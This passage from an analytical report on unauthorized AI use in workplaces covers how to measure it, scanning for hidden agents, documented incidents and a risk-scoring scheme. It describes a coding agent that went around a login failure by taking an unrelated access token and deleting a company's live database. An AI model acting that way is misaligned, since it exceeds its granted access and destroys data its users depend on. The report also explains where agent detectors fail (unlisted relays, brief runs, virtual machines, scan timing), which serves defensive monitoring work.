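Ling and colleagues showed the results to a second group of students, who mostly attributed the gap between the first group's two answers to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. Imas therefore believes the true share is close to 90 percent, though he acknowledges that nobody checked the students' computers. The second group could only guess at other people's motives, and the first group may have overestimated their peers' AI use.

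Questions about colleagues' AI use need even more care, because many people can report the same user. Suppose 17 percent of hospital staff use unauthorized tools, and each person knows the habits of three randomly chosen colleagues. Each person then has a 43 percent chance (1 − 0.83³) of knowing at least one user. Wolters Kluwer's 40 percent is about what we would expect if everyone had answered honestly, so it isn't evidence that the 17 percent is too low.

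Imas points out that where an employer encourages AI, people who avoid it may instead exaggerate their use. An employer should therefore ask employees both about their own use and about use by "people who do your job". The difference between the answers suggests whether employees are understating or exaggerating their own use. The survey should never ask about named colleagues, because employees would then be informing on each other.

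Another technique uses a secret coin toss to protect each respondent. People answer "yes" on heads and truthfully on tails. If 60 percent say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails, so roughly 20 percent of staff use AI. The coin toss makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, against 6 for a direct question. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods for reducing this kind of bias can confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

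### Expense claims and login records

An organization can use expense claims to count the AI subscriptions that employees have asked it to pay for. The finance department already has the claims, so checking them takes little work and intrudes little, but it misses every free account. In Everett, a search of the city's payments would have found only the four employees with paid subscriptions. Employees may also stop claiming for AI tools once they learn why the organization is reading their claims.

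Login records show who signed in with a company identity, but a work email address does not prove that the employer's contract applies. In Akamai's data, 47 percent of AI conversations ran under personal identities. Of the rest, 14.4 percent, or almost 8 percent of all conversations, used a corporate email address with a personal subscription. In total, about 55 percent fell outside the employer's contract. A firm that sorted accounts by email address alone would wrongly count the personal subscriptions under corporate addresses as covered. It could search staff mailboxes for sign-up messages from AI companies, but that is far more intrusive than reading login records.

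### Network logs

A network log counts connections to AI services, including those that staff forgot or preferred not to mention, but it can identify only services that someone has listed. Canale and Soulis give the example of Microsoft's discovery product, which has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and cannot find any that are missing from it.

To learn what staff send, the employer has to inspect the content. The security vendor Netskope did this for its 2026 report on cloud threats and counted violations of data policies, such as an employee pasting source code or customer records into a chatbot. The average organization had 223 violations a month, twice as many as a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of AI users tripled and monthly prompts rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000.

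Detected violations therefore fell by a third per user and by two thirds per prompt, from about 37 per thousand prompts to about 12. These rates are rough because they divide one figure for a typical organization by another. Staff may have become more careful, new users may have had less sensitive work, or existing users may have added many harmless prompts to a few risky ones.

A fourth possibility is that the software missed a larger share of violations in the second year. Half of organizations have no enforceable data policy for AI, according to Netskope, so their staff can send sensitive data without anyone detecting it. If the software caught 60 percent of violations in the first year and 20 percent in the second, the true rate per prompt did not fall. If detection improved, the true rate fell by more than two thirds. Netskope is right that 223 probably understates the exposure, but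 we can't tell from the figures whether staff became more or less careful. Comparisons between firms have the same problem. The quarter of organizations with the most violations average 2,100 a month, but some of them may just detect a larger share of their violations.

Content inspection reduces staff privacy the most, because a person or a program reads what staff type. Leaving the traffic encrypted only partly protects their privacy. Canale and Soulis cite researchers who inferred the topic of 53 percent of an AI assistant's answers from the encrypted traffic alone.

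### Scanning computers for agents

Inventories miss home-made agents, and a security team can't identify them by behavior alone. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so does ordinary automation. For example, when a programmer installs a software package with a standard tool, the tool downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands.

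Canale and Soulis give a short proof of this by replacing the AI service an agent contacts with an ordinary one, such as a public index of software packages. The result, which they call a behavioural twin, is the same program with the same connections and commands, but no AI. A detector that considers only behaviour receives identical information about both, so it must either flag both or miss both. More detailed measurements, such as response timing, might separate real agents from real automation, but the researchers did not test that.

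Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program connects to. It looks for programs that run commands and contact a service listed in its catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. The researchers tested it on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 ordinary programs, three of which behave like the agents. They ran each test five times and counted a program as flagged if Agent Detector flagged it in most runs.

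| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary programs wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI products | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, in programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of these cases, and every scan came within seconds of an agent starting. The program found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five runs. In separate tests, it missed an agent that connected through an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds and one inside a virtual machine.

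The scan's timing is a serious weakness. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and the scan can tell them apart only while Windows still stores the name the agent looked up. In the tests, Windows kept the name for five minutes at most, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour, unless the agent's provider has its own addresses.

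Agents that work in bursts are also hard to detect. The researchers ran one that called its AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection after each call. They scanned for it at 40 random moments and detected it 15 times.

Suppose such an agent works for ten minutes a day at varying times, and the scan runs every hour. The chance that a scan falls within those ten minutes is one in six, and the chance of detection is about 6 percent a day and 72 percent over twenty working days. But an agent that runs on a schedule may never be running during a scan. The test showed this by accident, because the scan and the agent both ran at regular times and a difference of about a second determined whether a run caught the agent. An employer should therefore scan at random times and treat one clean scan as only weak evidence that no agent is present.

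Agent Detector does not read prompts or files, but Canale and Soulis point out that its hourly results add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least fifty employees must also consult the works council. In any country, scanning secretly could damage trust, because staff who find out have good reason to doubt that the next survey is anonymous.

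### When unlisted tools multiply faster than anyone retires them

A single count goes out of date quickly if unlisted items produce new ones faster than they disappear. In Canale and Soulis's growth model, the average unlisted item produces σφ new items each month and a share δ disappears, so next month's stock is (1 − δ + σφ) times this month's, plus what the users of agents create.

With σφ at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, as in the earlier example, the multiplier is 1.05. In the researchers' illustration, each user of an agent also creates half an item a month. If we assume for simplicity that everyone uses an agent from the start and that no items exist yet, the firm has about 8 items per employee after one year, 22 after two and 48 after three. If δ is 0.15 instead, meaning 15 percent of items disappear each month, the multiplier is 0.95. The stock then reaches about 7 items per employee after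 two years and levels off at 10, ten times the level in their model without agents.

People abandon some items on their own, but an employer can deliberately retire only what it has found. Canale and Soulis quote a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in their organizations. Suppose existing items give rise to 10 percent more each month, staff abandon 5 percent of all items, and the firm retires 30 percent of the visible third, which is 10 percent of the total. Total retirement is then 15 percent a month, which seems to be enough. But if the hidden two thirds stay hidden and produce more hidden items, the hidden group still grows by 5 percent a month. Finding new kinds of item may then matter more than retiring the known kinds faster.

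All these numbers are illustrative, and a real firm would run out of useful things to automate. The model is better for deciding what to measure than for forecasting. A firm that repeats its scans can estimate how many items disappear each month and how many appear without a person creating them.

### Developers' computers and managers' accounts

Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 working environments on developers' computers. About 51 percent of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that connects an agent to files or other services. Yet Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found in interviews that senior staff at Australian infrastructure operators knew of almost no hidden agents.

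Both findings can be true, because software developers are the employees most likely to install such tools, and many people at a water company do other work. An installed MCP server is a component, so its presence does not show that an agent is running or that anyone has forbidden it. The vendor also has a commercial interest in a high figure, while the interviewees knew only what had come to their attention. A scan at one of those operators would provide better evidence than either source.

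### One firm, three counts

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, each with a company laptop. It wants to know how many of them used an unapproved AI tool or account for work last month, but the three methods it tries give different answers.

| Method | First count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | 200 people | 120 of 600 respondents said yes, scaled up to the whole firm |
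| Network log | 380 laptops | Any connection to an unapproved AI service |
| Computer scan | 70 laptops | Any trace of an unapproved AI program or agent |

The network log overstates how many employees chose to use unapproved AI tools for work. The scan shows that on 90 of the 380 laptops, the only connection came from an AI feature that a supplier had switched on in approved software. Someone should assess that feature, but its connection is not evidence that an employee chose an unapproved tool. The firm picks 58 of the other 290 users at random, promises not to punish anyone and asks what they were doing. This reduces trust somewhat, because these people are not anonymous. Of the 58, 46 say they used AI for work and 12 say their use was private. Applying the same proportion to all 290 gives an estimate of 230 people who used AI for work.

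The scan found traces of AI on 70 laptops, but on 25 of them the traces were leftovers or programs that nobody had opened that month. The other 45 had programs in use, and 35 of those laptops were already in the network log. The remaining 10 were missing from it because the model ran on the laptop itself or the program used an unlisted service. The firm's count of people who used unapproved AI on a laptop is now 240.

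Only the survey covers phone use. Of the 120 people who said yes, 90 had used a laptop and 30 only a phone, which scales up to 150 laptop users and 50 phone-only users. But the estimate from the logs and the scan is 240 laptop users, 1.6 times the survey figure. Some users evidently hid their use or did not respond. If the survey missed phone-only users at the same rate, there are about 80 of them, and the total is about 320.

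That figure is uncertain because the follow-up included only 58 people, so chance alone could put the total between 280 and 360. If everyone who claimed private use was actually using AI for work, the total would be about 400. The firm can reasonably report 280 to 400 people, at least 40 percent more than its survey suggested.

The firm should report the 45 laptops separately, because agents can do more than a chatbot in a browser. It should give 45 as a minimum, because an hourly scan misses some agents. The survey had no question about whether staff had used the approved assistant for purposes nobody had assessed, so that informal use is still uncounted.

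## How to sort harmless uses from dangerous ones

A firm that finds 300 people using unapproved AI can't investigate them all at once, so it has to decide which uses to look at first. Many of these people are probably just rewording emails, but AI use at work can do serious harm by sending data to an outside service, by putting unchecked output into an official record, or by letting an agent act with its user's access rights. At least one case of each is well documented.

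### Data sent to an outside service

In March 2025, a temporary employee of the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. According to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet held information about 2,031 people involved in a housing program, including their names, addresses, dates of birth and some health details. The agency had not authorized the tool, and nothing in its account suggests that a manager knew about the upload. The agency did not tell the public until October, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025).

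No reviewer could have caught this mistake, because nobody checks what employees paste into a browser before they send it. Only a technical barrier could have stopped it. The agency has since limited manual downloads from core systems such as its grants software and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. It also wrote a data breach policy, added guidance on AI to its privacy plan and expanded staff training.

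The agency has found no evidence that anyone else obtained the data and considers the risk of misuse low, which may well be right. But it can't take back a person's date of birth or medical history, so it has to keep watching for the data online.

### Unchecked output in an official record

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which assesses the safety of public events, to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa. The group agreed on October 16. After public criticism, it asked the police to put their evidence in writing so it could reconsider the decision on October 24.

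The police report described a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. Britain's chief inspector of constabulary investigated. His report to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), says a member of the force told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot.

The invented match could not have led to the ban, because the group agreed to the ban eight days before it considered the police report that mentioned the match. Many accounts say the match led to the ban, including OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. AI may still have contributed in another way. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that a police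 letter of October 10 contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know about the search. In December he told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI, although by then people within the force had disclosed the search. He corrected his evidence in writing a few days later. The MPs concluded that he had not meant to mislead them, but criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". They also saw evidence that this use of Copilot was unauthorized.

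The force has a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the report. Cooke found that some of the material never passed through it and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. A quick check of West Ham's past fixtures would also have exposed the error.

Guildford's temporary successor switched Copilot off across the force until it had a policy and guidelines, according to Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*. That removed one source of false statements but did not fix how the force checked claims, so it would still have trouble with false statements even without AI. The same police report also said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200.

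Two American judges had a check that should have caught errors, but their staff published drafts that had not gone through it. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research on a securities case. Judge Julien Neals's chambers released the draft on June 30, 2025, and withdrew it after defence lawyers pointed out mistakes three weeks later. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order issued on July 20. The order paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The court replaced it three days later. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reported that the New Jersey ruling contained quotations that did not exist and that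 the Mississippi order mentioned parties and allegations unconnected to the case.

Judge Neals (2025) wrote that the intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone, which violated both his policy and the law school's. He had only explained his policy aloud, but has since put it in writing and strengthened the review of drafts. Judge Wingate (2025) did not say whether he knew his clerk was using AI. His chambers now require a second clerk to review every draft and attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final draft.

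The printed copies are probably the most useful of these changes, because nobody can print a nonexistent case from a legal database. An intern can ignore a written ban on AI as easily as a spoken one, and a strict ban would be awkward to apply because both judges say their citation-checking software has AI built in.

Deloitte's Australian firm reviewed its AI output, but errors still got through. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm to examine the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients, and had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing code. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter to the Department of Finance that, shortly before delivering the work, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to complete the citations and shorten a summary of a court case. The published report cited books and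 papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors, according to Newsday (2025).

The client, the employment department, did not know that the team had used AI for the citations. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors to the employment department. But that department's deputy secretary replied in *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025) that Deloitte had "at no point" told it that AI was the cause.

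Deloitte had trained the team to compare AI output with the original sources. Its reviewers corrected some errors and missed others. They could have found the invented works quite easily by checking the finished references against the complete source list the team had given the tool, and questioning any work that was not on it.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a full review, and the firm corrected the report while standing by its findings. Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22 percent of the A$440,000 fee, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The corrected report has a new passage on AI, but according to a Deloitte letter released with Rishniw's correspondence, it covers the code analysis that the department had approved. In the letter, Deloitte does not mention any such disclosure for the citation work, which had caused the trouble.

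### An agent with its user's access rights

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its founder was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The AI agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It searched for another way in and found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live customer database. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

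The volume also held the backups, and the newest other copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On April 27 he announced that the hosting company, Railway, had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

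Crane had set up the agent himself, so everyone concerned knew that AI was in use. But nobody had assessed what the agent could access. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete databases.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have limited the token's access. He writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that the company offers narrower tokens, but concedes that its process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

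When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything, a delay that would have made this deletion harmless. The agent sent its command through an older interface that had no such delay, and Railway has now added one. Crane had relied on safety rules in the agent's instructions, but nothing enforced them. After the deletion, he asked the agent why it had done it, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened.

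### What IBM's breach studies can and cannot show

These cases show how harm happens but not how often. The most quoted figures on frequency come from IBM's annual data breach studies. Shadow AI was involved in 20 percent of cases in the 2025 study and 43 percent in the 2026 study. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes shadow AI's share of security incidents as having more than doubled in a year.

All 602 organizations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The study therefore measured how often shadow AI appears among breaches. Its results don't show that shadow AI gives a firm a 43 percent chance of a breach, or that shadow AI became twice as dangerous. An employer who wants to know how often firms with shadow AI suffer breaches would also need data on firms that had none.

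Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 firms suffer a breach in a year, and that shadow AI plays a part in 43 of those breaches. If staff at 9,000 of the firms use shadow AI, about 0.5 percent of those firms have a breach involving it. If staff at only 2,000 firms use it, the figure is over 2 percent. IBM's sample would look the same in both cases. It is even less useful for estimating the risk per user, because it doesn't count users.

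The increase is just as hard to interpret. If twice as many firms had shadow AI in the second year, its share of breaches could roughly double without any single use becoming riskier. Investigators may also have got better at looking for it, and an incident can involve shadow AI without being caused by it.

IBM's 2025 study also compared breached organizations with one another. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at those with a high level of shadow AI, according to *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Kessem, 2025). That difference is about 15 percent of the year's average breach cost of $4.44 million. This comparison is more useful because it concerns what happens after a breach, and all the firms compared had been breached. The AI still may not have caused the extra cost, because a company that has lost track of its AI tools has probably lost track of other things that make a breach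 expensive.

### Four questions

An employer can't use these studies to estimate its own risk, but it can rank the uses it has found by how risky they are. It should score each use separately, because employees may use the same chatbot to reword a public notice and to work on a patient's file. Four questions cover what went wrong in the cases above.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the data the tool can reach? | Public, or invented for testing | Internal, or personal data in a service the employer has assessed for it | Personal or confidential data in an unassessed service, or logins that open more than the task needs |
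| What does the output decide? | Only the wording, or what the user reads next | Part of something that others rely on | A person's rights, money or health, or the state of a live system |
| Can the action be undone? | Yes, quickly and completely | Partly, or only after people have acted on it | No, or nobody knows |
| Who checks it? | Someone who compares every item with its source before it takes effect | Someone who reads it through, or checks a sample | Nobody, or someone who looks only afterwards |

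Adding up the scores gives a rough order in which to deal with the uses. A total of 6 is not twice as dangerous as a total of 3, and a low total can hide one serious problem, so the employer also needs some rules for stopping a use:

- If the data scores 2, the use stops until someone has changed the data, the service or the access. A check can't help here, because the data has already left when the checker sees the result.
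- If the output or the undo question scores 2, the use stops unless the check scores 0. A careful reviewer can catch a false statement or a destructive command before it does anything.
- Any other use with a total of 3 or more can continue while someone assesses it. Below 3, the employer only needs to record it.

None of the questions is about whether the employer has approved the tool. Approval still matters for the data because it comes with a contract, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked the details in the tool's output, such as a football fixture.

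### Six uses scored

The uses in this table are invented, although several resemble the cases above. The four scores are in the same order as the questions.

| Use | Approved tool? | Data, output, undo, check | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk rewords a public notice about roadworks in a free chatbot and checks each line against the original | No | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Record |
| A grants officer has a free chatbot sort a list of applicants that includes health details, then looks over the result | No | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 6 | Stop |
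| An analyst asks an assistant for past events to cite in a safety report to a licensing panel, and nobody opens the sources | Yes | 0, 2, 1, 2 | 5 | Stop |
| A consultant has an assistant format a report's references, and a colleague reads them through | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Assess |
| A coding agent runs without supervision on a laptop that holds an unrestricted hosting token | Yes | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | Stop |
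| An engineer runs an unlisted coding agent on a separate copy of the software with invented data, and tests every change before release | No | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Record |

The analyst's approved assistant scores 5 and the clerk's free chatbot scores 1. An employer that went only by its list of approved tools would pursue the clerk and leave the analyst alone. The scores of the two coding agents differ even more, and again the approved one is more dangerous.

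The scores also help identify the easiest way to reduce the risk. If the analyst opens a reliable source for every event, the check score falls from 2 to 0 and the use can continue while someone assesses it. The grants officer could move to a service that the employer has assessed for health data and where it can delete files. That would lower the data and undo scores to 1 each, for a total of 4.

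For the approved coding agent, the employer could replace the token with one that can only manage web addresses, and make every deletion wait 48 hours. The data, output and undo scores would then each fall to 1, and the total to 5, without anyone watching the agent more closely. This is useful because people tend to approve an agent's actions less carefully over time.

The person using the tool often can't answer all four questions. Crane would have said that his agent was working on a test copy and that the token only managed web addresses. Deloitte's team could honestly have said that it reviewed everything. So the employer should test the answers where it can, by looking up what a token permits or trying to restore a backup. To verify the check, it should ask for evidence that the check leaves behind, like the printed cases in Wingate's chambers. An answer that nobody can support scores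 2.

### The case that most informal use is benign

Most informal use in the Australian interviews and the Seattle chats, such as drafting emails, is low-stakes. If a large minority of employees break AI rules, as the Melbourne survey indicates, and each does so many times a year, the known serious incidents are very few by comparison. Even these incidents mostly ended better than they might have. Railway recovered the database, the courts replaced their orders, and the agency in New South Wales has seen no misuse of the data.

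I would expect this argument to hold for most individual uses. Its weak point is how the incidents came to light.

Of these failures, only the deleted database was obvious. The false citations and quotations came to light because an academic read a report in his own field and because lawyers were defending a client. Journalists were the first to question the police report publicly. Most office documents never get readers like these, and leaked data is even harder to notice.

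Recorded incidents involving sensitive data and AI tools are rising, but AI use has grown quickly too, so the higher counts don't show that a typical use has become more dangerous. Denmark's data protection authority is receiving more and more reports from public employees about citizens' data shared with services such as ChatGPT, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). The Dutch authority has also seen an increase, and found that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93 percent rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data. Some of the increase in reports to regulators may come from people learning that they have to report.

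Evidence from the Dutch city of Eindhoven is more troubling because it didn't depend on anyone complaining. In autumn 2025 the council checked a sample of its own outgoing traffic and found that staff had uploaded personal data to public AI websites. Most of the data came from departments that provide care and support, and it included documents under the Dutch Youth Act. The council banned public AI sites on October 23. Illingworth (2026), in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, relays a later report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month, and that OpenAI had not confirmed deleting them. We don't know how many harmless uses there were that month, so most use may still have been harmless, but staff clearly uploaded files that should have stayed inside the council more than rarely.

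An employer can test the claim by scoring a random sample of its own staff's AI uses. It should also check every factual statement in some finished documents against a source. The claim would be doubtful if a substantial share of the sampled uses met one of the rules for stopping, or if the people who signed the documents had often missed errors.

An employer still has work to do after a random sample of AI uses turns up no dangerous ones. Suppose 300 employees each use AI ten times a week, for a total of 3,000 uses. If a random sample of 300 uses contains no dangerous ones, the employer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all uses are dangerous, but there could still be almost 30 dangerous uses every week.

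## Why staff bypass the rules and keep quiet about it

An employer can stop a dangerous AI use, but the same use will probably appear in another team unless the employer learns why it began. A grants officer who pastes health details into a free chatbot may be short of time, may not know the rule, or may have seen the director do the same. She may have other reasons for keeping quiet about it, because many people hide AI use that nobody has forbidden.

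### What managers at Australian utilities saw

The senior staff whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed at 27 Australian infrastructure operators also explained what they thought was causing informal AI use. The researchers held one interview of 45 to 60 minutes with each operator between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten operators supplied energy, ten ran water and sewerage services, and seven worked in communications. Three researchers coded six interviews together to agree on a scheme, then coded the rest separately and compared their readings. This method is good for identifying what kinds of causes exist but can't measure how common each one is.

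Interviewees mostly attributed informal AI use to the time it saved. It cut hours from drafting and summarizing and helped staff meet deadlines, and some organizations knowingly allowed it until they had a tool of their own to offer. AI tools were also very easy to access. "Everybody has Gemini on their phone", one person said. Internal systems were often a poor alternative, with some databases dating from the 1980s, so staff who needed to pull information together looked elsewhere.

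Approval was slow for reasons specific to regulated industries. Some operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years, so an AI product that nobody foresaw at the start of one cycle may have no budget until the next. Executives talked enthusiastically about AI, and staff took this as permission to experiment, although the rules had not caught up. Training covered sensitive data but rarely unapproved AI, so people used their own judgment. Administrators who "can install anything" sometimes installed software without asking, and when vendors switched on new AI features, curious employees tried them before anyone had assessed them.

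In several organizations, staff were already using ChatGPT when the first policy appeared. They kept using it out of habit, without ever deciding to break a rule, and one interviewee blamed "inertia" for this.

The main weakness of the study is that 25 of the 32 interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital, data and AI work. They were mostly explaining other people's behaviour, though one admitted using unapproved AI for a technical report. A manager may give "productivity" as the reason where a team member would say that two colleagues left and nobody replaced them. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed local habits on the front line. The interviewees also insisted that staff meant well. That is probably true of most staff, but managers would have had trouble seeing the exceptions.

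### The reasons users give

In Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), 45 percent of the health-care staff who had used unapproved AI gave a faster workflow as their main reason, and 24 percent said the tool worked better than the approved ones. The figures come from only about 88 people, so the 45 percent could be off by 10 points either way.

Among users of unapproved AI, 26 percent of clinicians but only 10 percent of administrators gave curiosity as their main reason. If the users were split evenly between the two groups, that is about eleven clinicians and four or five administrators, too few to base a policy on. The survey provides stronger evidence against the idea that unapproved AI use is a habit of the young. Only 14 percent of clinicians with less than five years' experience had used it.

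A 2026 survey by Ricoh, which sells office technology, suggests similar reasons. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) reports that 45 percent of workers said they used unapproved AI at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53 percent said that approved tools created extra work and friction. The article calls speed the most common reason despite its lower percentage, but the two figures may well be percentages of different groups, so they shouldn't be ranked.

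Emmanuelle Vaast, who heads McGill University's management faculty, told the same outlet that companies usually leave approval to the IT department, which focuses on security and can't always anticipate what people need for their jobs. Vaast also warned that an employee who works faster with AI may leave others with more checking to do. That employee would honestly report a faster workflow, and the survey wouldn't capture the extra checking.

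"Faster" is an ambiguous answer. A nurse with too many patients and a nurse who wants to leave at five could both give it, but a lighter workload would change only the first nurse's reason for using the tool.

### The example set by leaders

Senior people seem more willing than their staff to put speed before controls, though the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. The security vendor BlackFog (2026) commissioned a survey of 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States. Channel Insider's *Blackfog* reports that 69 percent of presidents and top executives considered speed more important than privacy or security, compared with 37 percent of administrative staff. Even if only 100 of the respondents were top executives, the 32-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

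Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a June 2026 Teramind report that gives the same two percentages. Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, who can't speak for administrative staff. The exact match suggests that Teramind reused BlackFog's numbers, so it would be wrong to count them twice. The article also claims that the leaders who set AI policy are the most likely to bypass it, but BlackFog's question measured only whether people believe that speed matters more than security, which is not the same as breaking a rule.

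There is little direct evidence of how leaders behave, beyond cases like the unlabeled AI-written letter from Everett's mayor. Staff notice both what managers do and what they tolerate. In BlackFog's survey, 21 percent of respondents thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved AI as long as the work was done on time.

### Hiding the traces as a skill

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 professionals between December 2024 and January 2025, including a trainee solicitor, an accountant and a university lecturer. All used generative AI for work at least once a week. The researchers excluded anyone whose employer explicitly prohibited it, so fear of punishment for breaking a ban can't explain the participants' silence. Some of their employers, however, had no clear policy.

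Some interviewees kept quiet because they expected disapproval. The solicitor said that older colleagues "look down on generative AI" and that it was best not to agitate them. Others removed the traces of AI because they thought its raw text was mediocre, and they saw their ability to fix it as proof of expertise. The lecturer said, "If you're very clever, no one actually knows you've used it". In his own writing, he avoided words such as "delves" and "underscores", which were supposed to give away students who used AI.

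Hiding AI use could also bring credit. A social media manager used AI to solve a colleague's spreadsheet problem and didn't tell her how he had done it. "She thought I was a genius", he said, and he believed this put him ahead. A few people found the subject too dull to raise. One software engineer said that nobody cared how he got the job done, and another compared raising it to consulting a colleague about every key press.

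Rewriting AI text can make it better, since the person has at least read it. But it also removes signs that might have prompted a reviewer to look harder, and it doesn't correct factual errors. A consultant can take out every "delves" and leave in an invented reference. An employer who treats natural-sounding prose as evidence of checking rewards staff for rewording the text, whether or not theyverified it.

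Xia and colleagues recruited regular users through an online platform, so their interviews explain why some people hide AI use but can't be used to estimate how many do.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Experiments suggest that these people are right to expect disapproval, at least from strangers. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In one, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to mention the tool. In another, 1,215 people rated invented employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help, and judged the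 AI users lazier and less competent than either of the other groups.

The penalty for using AI depended on the judge and the task. When 1,718 people played hiring managers and were paid based on how well the person they chose performed, those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who did. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI, such as writing personalized emails.

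*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested how disclosing AI use affects trust, in 13 experiments with over 5,000 people, according to the news site Verdict. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI 20 percent less. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference.

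Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. Whether this gives employees a reason to disclose it themselves depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers a client's trust by 18 percent and that exposure would lower it by 30 percent. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 60 percent (18 divided by 30). The 30 percent is an invented figure, but for most office documents the chance of exposure is much lower than 60 percent. The calculation leaves out the harm an undisclosed error might do to the client, which is what should worry the employer.

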